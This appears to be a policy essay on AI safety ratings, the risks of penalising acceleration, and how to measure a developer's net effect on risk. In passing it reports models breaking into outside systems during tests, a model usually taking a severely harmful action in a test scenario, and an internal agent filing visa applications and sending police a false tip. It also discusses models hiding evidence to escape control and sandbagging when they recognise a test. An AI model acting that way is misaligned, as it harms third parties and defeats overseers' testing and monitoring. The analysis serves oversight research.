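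- Google DeepMind faced complaints of retaliation and dissent among employees over military contracts.
- OpenAI allegedly fired an employee, Ryan Beiermeister, in a case that the graders counted against its record.

Anthropic is the exception, and it also has the highest governance grade. But one company is not enough to show that better policies lead to better treatment of employees.

Three of the four indicators in this domain concern whistleblowing. Two of those cover the company's policy and one covers its culture and record, so a well-written policy can partly offset a bad record unless the graders decide otherwise. The graders disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no reported cases of retaliation. Some gave them credit for that, while others thought there was too little to evaluate.

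FLI also found that executives' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This counts against any index that gives credit for commitments, including FLI's own.

### METR's review and what keeps risk low

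METR has seen evidence that FLI's graders have not. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm, from very low to low. In October METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

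METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. An index that relies mainly on public evidence would probably have overrated that monitoring.

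METR had disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning before. In February, Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside review can evidently find weaknesses that a published policy does not reveal, which is a point in favour of the reports Anthropic introduced along with its weaker pledge.

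METR's finding changes how to interpret a practice grade. If METR is right, the residual hazard from misaligned models at Anthropic is low because the exposure weight is still low, not because its practices remove much of the danger.

Suppose a developer has an exposure weight of 10 and its practices remove 20% of the danger, leaving a residual hazard of 8. If the weight doubles and the practices stay the same, the residual hazard doubles to 16. To keep it at 8, the practices would have to remove 60% of the danger, triple the original share. The developer could earn a much better grade for that improvement without becoming any safer.

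By the same reasoning, the differences between companies matter less for now. If safeguards contribute little to the low misalignment risk at the highest-graded company, a rival with equally capable models and poorer practices may currently pose a similar risk. The difference in risk should grow as models improve, if the better practices also work on stronger models. METR's review was about misalignment, so it doesn't show that safeguards against misuse, such as filters for questions about biological weapons, also contribute little.

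### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the four companies known to have had models break into outside systems during tests, and they are also the four highest-graded companies in FLI's index. If break-ins were unrelated to grades, the chance that these four companies out of nine would be exactly the top four would be 1 in 126. Taken literally, this result means that good grades go with more break-ins.

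A better explanation is that these companies run more tests of capable models, look harder at the results or publish more of what they find. The number of incidents the public hears about is:

reported incidents = rate × activity × share found × share disclosed

Suppose a careful company has 1 incident per million runs of its AI agent, carries out 8 million runs, finds 75% of its incidents and discloses all of those. It reports 1 × 8 × 0.75 × 1 = 6 incidents. A careless company has 4 incidents per million runs, carries out 2 million runs, finds 25% of its incidents and discloses half of those. It reports 4 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 incident. The careless company has four times as many incidents per run but reports a sixth as many.

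The number of incidents a company reports can depend heavily on the share it finds, and a company that never searched would report none. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face case, and it identified three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Its review of about 141,000 test runs missed some transcripts with internet access, including those from the January case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

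Candour about small lapses can also make a company look worse. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anyone counting broken promises would mark Anthropic down for these lapses, but not a company that kept quiet about worse ones.

Even with perfect reporting, there would be too few companies to compare. With nine companies, a correlation between grades and incidents has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.4 in either direction, a study of nine companies would have less than a one in five chance of detecting it. A four in five chance would require about 47 companies. Chatterji and colleagues had 588 companies in their study of pollution.

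The companies also differ in ways that affect both grades and incidents. Tegmark told Krishan he would not speculate on whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest". Wealthy companies can afford safety teams and reports that raise their grades, and they have more users who might come to harm.

No catastrophes have occurred by which to compare developers, and counting break-ins may be a poor substitute. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. A model with the goal of escaping control would have reason to behave well in tests and hide evidence of its actions, so the most dangerous developer might have very few incidents to report.

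## How companies respond to ratings, and whether penalizing acceleration would backfire

Companies respond to ratings, but not always as the rater intended. Some heavy polluters cut their emissions after a poor rating, while surgeons whose death rates became public operated on healthier patients. No rater has yet penalised an AI developer for acceleration. A penalty might slow developers down or lead them to hide how fast they are moving, depending partly on its design.

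### Polluters after a bad rating

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred companies around the time that KLD, an early ESG rater, extended its environmental ratings to companies it had not covered before. KLD chose the timing, so the comparison between newly rated companies and others was not skewed by companies volunteering to be rated. According to Chicago Booth's summary, companies with poor ratings tended to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected the response to be strongest where improvement was cheap or where a company had most to gain.

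A good rating may lead a company to do worse. According to *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), companies that KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s later performed worse because of the rating. Anthropic seems to fit this pattern, since it weakened its pause pledge after coming first in three editions of FLI's index. But Meta retreated from its pledge after grades of F and D, so complacency after a good grade doesn't convincingly explain the industry's retreat.

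Rating many companies at once seems to help. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated manufacturers cut their emissions further when more of their peers were also rated, Chicago Booth reports. Unrated companies also responded to their peers' ratings, but only in highly regulated industries. Their managers may have expected KLD to rate their companies next.

### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

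New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice signs of frailty that aren't in the data. Surgeons could therefore improve their published records by choosing healthier patients.

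Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether they did. They used Medicare records on about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, and on elderly bypass patients, to compare the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed at the same pace everywhere, such as better drugs. The heart attack patients served as a check, because hospitals have little choice about which emergencies they admit.

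After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would imply, judging by how much hospital care they needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group had not become healthier, so the change came from which patients surgeons operated on. A heart attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients.

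Sicker patients did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. The one clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients reached teaching hospitals. But hospital spending also rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

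Most of the earlier studies that credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements had looked only at people who had the operation. If surgeons avoid the patients most likely to die, the published death rate can fall while more people die overall. An AI developer could similarly improve its record by skipping the tests most likely to produce bad results. For example, a developer worried about its grade might not run a test like Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution, in which Mythos 5 usually took a severely harmful action.

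### Polluters whose capital cost more

ESG investing is supposed to make it more expensive for dirty ("brown") companies to raise money than for clean ("green") ones. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, asked what a company does to the environment when that happens. They call the answer its impact elasticity:

impact elasticity = change in environmental impact / change in cost of capital

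One study sorted more than 3,000 large companies into five groups by emissions relative to revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020. When capital became more expensive, the dirtiest group emitted significantly more per unit of output, while the cleanest group barely changed. Cleaner production usually requires a large investment that pays off slowly, so a company short of money keeps its old, dirty plant running.

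The cleanest companies also had little left to improve. The average brown company emitted 261 times as much as the average green one, according to Hartzmark and Shue. They compare Travelers, an insurer that emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a building materials company that emitted about 5.1 million. If Martin Marietta undid its efficiency gains since 2016, it would add about 30 times Travelers' annual emissions.

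These results don't show that avoiding brown companies raises pollution overall. A company that can't raise money eventually shrinks, and its total emissions fall even if it pollutes more per unit of output. Hartzmark and Shue also had to study all changes in the cost of capital, not just those caused by green investors. They say the net effect depends on what the investors want to achieve.

A rater might want an AI developer to shrink. Frontier training needs a lot of money, so more expensive capital would slow a developer directly. But if the developer also cut safety research that is slow to produce returns and rushed out products to earn cash, each advance it made would be more dangerous. A grade from FLI probably has little effect on the cost of capital, given how easily Anthropic raised money after a C+.

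### What AI companies did after FLI's requests

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed improvements it wanted from each company. Its evidence from June 2026 shows how much progress the companies had made on several of them.

| Request in July 2025 | Companies asked | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published one |
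| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai (then Zhipu AI), DeepSeek | Neither had |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven companies in the index | The graders found no explicit strategy even at the three leaders |

The publication of whistleblowing policies is the change most likely to have resulted from the index. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy, and FLI noted that it did so after journalists had revealed clauses restricting criticism of the company. Anthropic then published its own, as FLI had asked, but it may have had other reasons to do so. California's SB 53 had meanwhile required an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates to the employee who reports one. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic signed, also mentions publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy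 risk culture.

None of these pressures was enough on its own, since Google DeepMind also signed the code and received the same request from FLI but still had no public policy. Meta's case suggests the law matters more. Meta told FLI that it was developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost identical to the wording in SB 53.

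xAI moved in the other direction. In 2026, for the first time since the index began, it failed to answer the survey that FLI sends to the companies it grades, and its overall grade fell from D to F. A company that expects a bad grade may see little point in spending staff time on the rater's questions. But the graders also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so perhaps nobody was available to answer. The missing survey could also have lowered the grade, because answering it is one of the indicators.

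The five companies that answered in 2026 were the five with the highest grades. Answering may raise a grade by giving graders more to credit, or careful companies may be more willing to answer. Without a comparable group of companies that FLI didn't rate, nobody can separate the index's effect from the effects of laws, journalists and the companies' own plans.

### Rewarding what a rater can measure

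In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when only some of a person's tasks are measurable, a stronger reward for those tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

A simple version shows when this does harm. Let m be a company's effort on safety work that a rater can measure and n its effort on safety work that a rater can't. The company gains r from each unit of m and b from each unit of n, so its payoff is:

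r·m + b·n − ½m² − ½n² − k·m·n

The two squared terms mean that more work of either kind becomes increasingly costly. The last term means that, if k is positive, work on one task makes the other more costly, for instance because the same staff do both. The company adds unmeasured work until another unit would cost as much as it gains, which happens at:

n = b − k·m

A higher reward r leads the company to do more measured work (m), and each extra unit displaces k units of unmeasured work (n), so n = b − km. Suppose b is 10, k is 0.5 and a new rating raises m from 6 to 10. Then n falls from 7 to 5. If a unit of unmeasured work prevents three times as much harm as a unit of measured work, total protection falls from 6 + 3 × 7 = 27 to 10 + 3 × 5 = 25, even though the company's grade goes up.

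Protecting model weights from theft is a plausible AI example, since FLI can't grade spending on it. A company with 20 security engineers could move five of them to writing public risk reports. Its grade would probably rise, and its weights would be easier to steal. But if writing the reports helped the engineers find weaknesses, k would be negative and rewarding the reports would improve security too.

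Holmström and Milgrom recommend weakening the reward for measured tasks when the unmeasured ones matter a great deal. For a rater, this is a reason not to attach large consequences to a grade that leaves out important work.

Goodhart's law describes a different problem. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control.

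A company can raise its FLI score for whistleblowing policies by changing the policy's wording, even if it handles reports the same way as before. FLI rates each policy on 29 items, groups them into five categories and averages the category scores. Anthropic has the highest average, 5.7 out of 10, but gets zero on the items for confirming receipt of a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Adding two sentences that promise both would raise its score in the investigations category from 3 to 7 and its overall average by 0.8.

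At present, a company that makes such promises has probably thought about how to handle reports. If every company copied the promises from FLI's list, readers could no longer infer that. FLI also rates whether companies regularly measure how well their reporting systems work. Such measurement would be harder to fake, and all nine companies score zero on it.

### How a penalty for acceleration could fail

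Much of the evidence that Anthropic is accelerating comes from figures it published about its own work. A penalty based on those figures would fall hardest on the company that disclosed the most, and that company's obvious response would be to stop publishing them.

A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own researchers and release a weaker one. It would then appear from its public record to have slowed down, but it might speed up, because computing power that would have served customers would be available for research. A developer that never released anything could avoid a rating. In 2025 FLI left out Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build extremely capable AI, because it had not deployed a frontier model.

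Outsiders may not learn about internal use for a long time. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments concerned months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The White House responded by ordering frontier companies to disclose such incidents immediately, which raters have no power to do.

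Companies may also stop cooperating. FLI depends on voluntary answers, and companies had already become much less willing to report to Stanford's transparency index, even though it doesn't penalize acceleration. A rater can discourage silence by assuming the worst about whatever a company doesn't disclose. This gives Anthropic a reason to answer, but it has less effect on a company that already has an F.

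Leakage is the movement of a penalised activity to companies that the penalty does not reach. Suppose a penalty persuades a developer to slow down, which would remove a points of risk if nobody else reacted. Other developers then make up a share L of the lost progress, and customers who switch to less careful developers add c points of risk. The net reduction in risk is:

(1 − L)·a − c

If a is 1 point, L is 60% and c is 0.5 points, the result is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the penalty raises total risk slightly. With these values of a and c, the penalty reduces risk only if L is below 50%. For a developer with no safety advantage over its rivals, c is about zero, and the penalty reduces risk as long as the rivals don't make up all of the lost progress. A penalty is therefore most likely to backfire when the developer is more careful than its rivals.

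Sharkey and Bromley's results suggest that leakage is not inevitable, since some unrated companies polluted less when their peers had ratings. But an AI developer can gain many customers by moving faster than a rival that has slowed down, while a factory doesn't usually gain customers by polluting more.

A crude penalty would also lower scores for useful work. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of software flaws that the owners could then fix, and Anthropic's research on supervising stronger models needed capable agents. As with the surgeons, the work that scores worst may do the most good. A rater could exempt defensive and safety work, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary capabilities research as safety research.

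### Four ways to design the penalty

The penalty would be hardest to ignore if it were part of the overall grade. Journalists report that grade, so a developer that accelerated AI development could publicly lose first place. But Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 0.38 points, so an uncertain estimate of acceleration could decide which company ranks first. A deduction of 0.4 points from Anthropic alone would put OpenAI ahead.

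A deduction's main weakness is that a company could earn the points back elsewhere. To offset a loss of 0.4 points overall, Anthropic would need to gain 2.4 points across the six domains, or 0.4 in each. It could do much of this by publishing more policies, without slowing down. A deduction also gives companies the strongest reason to hide evidence, because that evidence would affect their main grade.

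Scoring acceleration separately, and never averaging it with other scores, prevents this trade. Readers would see that a company has good practices and that it is also speeding up the field. The company would keep its credit for testing and disclosure, so it would have less reason to stop cooperating. The main weakness is that a bad acceleration score may impress people who don't worry about acceleration. A developer preparing to sell shares could present the worst score in the industry as proof that it has the best technology.

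Another possibility is a penalty only when a company's capabilities outrun its stated safeguards. Suppose a rater puts both on a scale from 0 to 5:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (capability level − safeguard level)

A company with capabilities at level 4 and safeguards at level 3 would receive a penalty of 1. It could remove the penalty by slowing down or by improving its safeguards, which makes this design easier for a company to accept. Defensive work would incur no penalty as long as safeguards kept up with capabilities. The rater would need to count safeguards as level 0 for companies that have never published a framework, because there would otherwise be no stated safeguards to compare with their capabilities.

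Companies could exploit the reliance on stated thresholds. FLI's graders found that these are rarely quantitative, and a company can drop one that its models are about to cross, as Anthropic may have done in February 2026. A rater could fix this by setting the thresholds itself. The more basic weakness is that a well-protected developer would face no penalty however much it sped up its rivals, so this design mostly measures the danger from a company's own systems. Weighting practices by capability has the same limitation.

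An index could reward a company for promising to slow down if named rivals did the same and an outside body could verify the slowdown. This design handles leakage better than the others because no company would slow down alone. It also gives companies less reason to hide their capabilities, at least until the commitment takes effect. It builds on positions that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have taken.

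Companies could collect credit for promising a pause they never expect to carry out. FLI points out that the existing proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A promise is also less likely to take effect the more rivals it depends on. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of joining, the probability is 0.8³ ≈ 51% for a promise that depends on three rivals and 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% for one that depends on eight. A rater could give a little credit for the promise and the rest only when the company accepts inspections.

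| Design | Hiding and refusing to cooperate | Leakage | Defensive and safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from the overall grade | Strongest incentive, since the main grade is at stake | Likely if the company slows down alone | Marked down unless exempt |
| Separate acceleration score | Weaker incentive, since the practice grade is safe | Likely if the company slows down alone | Marked down, but without lowering the practice grade |
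| Penalty where capability outruns safeguards | Incentive to understate capability and overstate safeguards | Less likely, since the company can improve its safeguards instead | Spared if safeguards keep up |
| Credit for conditional commitments | Little incentive until the slowdown begins | Least likely, unless important developers stay outside | Depends on what the agreement restricts |

A separate score for acceleration does the least damage if the estimate is wrong, because the error doesn't affect the practice grade. A rater could combine this score with credit for conditional commitments, which would let companies improve their ratings without falling behind competitors. Deducting from the overall grade looks like the worst choice, since it gives the most weight to the acceleration estimate, which is the least certain number.

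A legislature could instead hold developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. This would give companies a reason to do safety work that raters can't see. However, Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. It would also do little about acceleration, because a developer would be liable for harm caused by its own systems but not for speeding up its rivals.

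### When slowing down together may be illegal

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

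The suit's claims are only allegations, and several executives can favour the same policy without having agreed on anything. But the suit shows a problem with giving credit for joint restraint. A commitment deserves more credit if it names the rivals, states what each must do and lets them check on one another, but those features also make it look more like an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell. If a rater drafted common terms and rewarded every company for signing them, its actions could be used as evidence of such an agreement.

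A waiver would remove much of this problem, but it may not come. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Until regulators provide it, a rater could give credit for forms of restraint that carry less legal risk. A company could decide alone to slow down, as FLI's graders want, or accept inspections by a government body. It could also lobby for a law that binds all its competitors, since US antitrust law generally protects companies that petition the government, even jointly.

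These options are weaker in other ways. A company that slows down alone is exposed to leakage, and a company gives up little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. Companies can also use the lawsuit as an excuse to promise nothing. A rater could test that excuse by asking a company whether it has sought guidance from regulators and what it would commit to if they approved.

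## What a rating of impact would have to measure

A rating of impact would have to estimate all three parts of a developer's net effect on risk, N = O + A − S. The rater would also have to specify the alternative world used for comparison. Suppose that in this world the developer withdraws its models today and stops building new ones, while its staff, customers and computing power go elsewhere. The rater would then need the following information.

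| Term | Input | Best available measure | Who holds the data | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Capability | Outside tests with the safeguards off | Developers and outside testers | Models may notice a test and hold back |
| O | Reach | Users, agents and what those agents can access, including inside the company | Developers | Nobody knows where the users would go instead |
| O | Tested safeguards | How often skilled attackers get through | Developers and the testers they hire | Real attackers differ from hired ones |
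| A | Lead at release | Months until another developer matches the model | Outside testers | Tests of released models miss unreleased ones |
| A | Speed-up of research by AI | Growth in a capability index, compared with an earlier period | Developers | The rivals' speed is uncertain |
| A | Computing power | Amount spent on research and training | Developers, cloud companies and chip suppliers | Rivals might have used the same chips |
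| A | Published capability methods | Methods that rivals adopted | Rivals | Rivals might have found them anyway |
| S | Safety methods | Methods that rivals adopted | Rivals | Laws or customers may have prompted the change |
| S | Effects on law | Change in a law's content or its chance of passing | Legislators and lobbyists | Many other people influenced the same law |

Outsiders can test released models, but companies hold most of the other data. The rivals of the company under review hold the data on its published methods and safety methods.

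### Own systems and their replacements

Capability, reach and safeguards together determine the danger from a developer's own systems, much as in a practice grade weighted by exposure, but test results would replace the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) score as the measure of how much danger the safeguards remove. These tests can still mislead if a model detects that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section, in its part on weapons of mass destruction, on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

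O also depends on where the developer's customers would go. Suppose 60% of a company's users would move to a rival whose systems are 1.5 times as dangerous per user, 30% would move to a second rival whose systems are twice as dangerous per user, and 10% would stop using AI. For each unit of danger from the company's systems, the rivals' systems would pose 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 units, so O is negative. If instead 40% would move to the first rival, 20% would move to the second, and 40% would stop using AI, the rivals' systems would pose 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 unit, and O would be zero.

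A company could estimate these shares from what its customers do during outages and price rises. The calculation suits harms that grow with the number of users. For a biological attack, the rater would instead have to ask whether a determined attacker could get equally good help from another model.

### How far ahead a developer is

The best public measure of a developer's lead is probably METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates an AI agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster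 than the humans.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that pace holds, a rater can convert the ratio of two developers' horizons, H₁ and H₂, into a lead:

lead in months = 3.6 × log₂(H₁ / H₂)

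A developer with a 24-hour horizon, when the best rival model has a 16-hour horizon, is about 3.6 × 0.58 ≈ 2.1 months ahead.

The measurement error can be much larger than the lead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's March 2026 time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling rate, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. METR had too few long tasks to give a more precise estimate, and its November update added some.

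Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he found that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of a real job that a model can do. The error matters less when comparing companies, because multiplying both horizons by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. If the factors were 33 for one company and 41 for the other, the lead would be wrong by only 3.6 × log₂(41 / 33) ≈ 1.1 months.

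The formula also assumes that equal ratios between time horizons are equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, far below the horizons of today's leading models, so it should have little effect on comparisons between them.

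A company whose models lead on verifiable tasks such as coding may not lead in research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If progress depends on choosing what to study, two companies whose models are equally good at coding could still be months apart in their research.

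### How much AI speeds up a developer's research

The factor of nearly two that FLI cited for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, in which case AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) when they shortened their forecasts for superhuman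 AI researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, so a rater without access to them could underestimate A.

Even with an exact figure for Anthropic's speed-up, we would need to know its closest rival's speed-up to work out how far Anthropic moves the frontier. Suppose a company and its closest rival start level, and the company works at 1.9 times the old pace for a year. It makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 × 1.9 = 22.8 months at the old pace. If the rival works at 1.7 times the old pace, it makes 20.4 months' worth of progress in that year and needs another 2.4 / 1.7 ≈ 1.4 months to reach the same point.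 If the rival has not sped up at all, it needs another 10.8 months. So the same speed-up brings the frontier forward by 1.4 months in the first case and 10.8 months in the second.

The evidence on rivals is less clear. In its October report, Google found that AI had automated parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

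Both accounts could be true, since Google released more Gemini 4 models between the report and the interview. But Google also had a reason to play down its speed in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about a run of successful releases, so a rater would need to see the index itself.

### Computing power and published methods

A rater must avoid counting computing power twice, since it also affects the capability index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. By contrast, Google partly attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power, according to Decrypt. The rater would also have to estimate who else would have used the chips. When chips are scarce, a developer that stops buying them leaves more for its rivals, so counting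 all its purchases would overstate its effect on the field.

For published capability methods, the rater would need to know which ones rivals adopted and how soon those rivals would have found them on their own. Rivals have little reason to reveal either, and the developer may withhold evidence too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about that information, withholding it lowers A but also prevents outsiders from checking the estimate of A. A rater who published all the evidence could add to the acceleration they were trying to measure.

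### Effects on rivals' safety and on law

Tracking the adoption of particular methods by other companies would measure S better than counting safety papers. An auditor at Google, for example, could ask where the company got the monitoring techniques in its Argon report, when it adopted them and how many dangerous actions they stop. The cause would still be in some doubt, because Google might have developed similar techniques anyway or adopted them to satisfy a regulator.

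A developer should get credit for a law only to the extent that it changed the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would remove 2 points of risk and a company's support raises its chance of passing from 40% to 45%. The company should get credit for the expected reduction, 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, even if the law passes. A company may support a law publicly but lobby against it privately, so a rater would need its correspondence with legislators as well as its press releases.

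### Developers' own estimates of marginal risk

Anthropic's current policy requires it to analyse marginal risk and the competitive landscape in its risk reports. Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds given what other developers are already doing, so the analysis addresses part of what an impact rating would have to measure. Anthropic also knows more than any outsider about its own models and plans.

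Anthropic's estimate of its own marginal risk is still an interested party's estimate, because a low result gives the company a reason to keep building and selling models. Anthropic also has to make assumptions about its rivals without seeing their internal data, and the result can depend almost entirely on those assumptions.

Outside reviewers have found problems in Anthropic's estimates of its own research speed. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of its report was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public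 statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to two the estimate was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models in question had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier review, of the February report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. These problems tended to make the danger look smaller, as one would expect from an interested party. But METR agreed in both reviews that the catastrophic risk was low, so the problems don't show that Anthropic's overall conclusions were wrong.

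Even an honest analysis can also make a company's marginal risk look misleadingly low. Suppose three companies sell models that could each help with the same attack, and together the models add 3 points of risk. An attacker needs only one of them, so withdrawing any one would barely change the risk. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, but withdrawing all three models would remove the full 3 points. A rater should therefore publish a joint figure for the leading developers alongside each company's own.

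### An example with ranges

Suppose a rater arrives at these invented ranges, in percentage points of risk:

- O is between −2 and −0.5.
- A is between 0.1 and 3.2.
- S is between 0.2 and 1.5.

N is −2 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −3.4 in the best case for the developer and −0.5 + 3.2 − 0.2 = +2.5 in the worst, so the rater doesn't know whether the developer makes the world safer or more dangerous.

The next table shows what would happen if the rater learned that the exact value of one term was the midpoint of its range.

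| What the rater learns | Range of N | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.4 to +2.5 | 5.9 |
| O is −1.25 | −2.65 to +1.75 | 4.4 |
| A is 1.65 | −1.85 to +0.95 | 2.8 |
| S is 0.85 | −2.75 to +1.85 | 4.6 |

The range for acceleration, A, most needs to narrow. If the rater could show that A is below 0.7, N would be negative for any values of O and S within their ranges. That would mean lowering the top of A's range from 3.2 to 0.7, which would remove about four-fifths of its width. Knowing the exact value of O or S alone would not settle the sign of N, wherever in its range that value fell.

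To show that the developer raises total risk, the rater would have to narrow A and at least one of the other two ranges. Narrowing A alone would not be enough, because even its maximum of 3.2 is less than the 3.5 points that O and S could remove together. If the rater narrowed A to between 2.8 and 3.2 and O to between −1.2 and −0.5, and left S's range unchanged, N would range from +0.1 to +2.5. The developer would then be raising total risk, because every value in that range is above zero.

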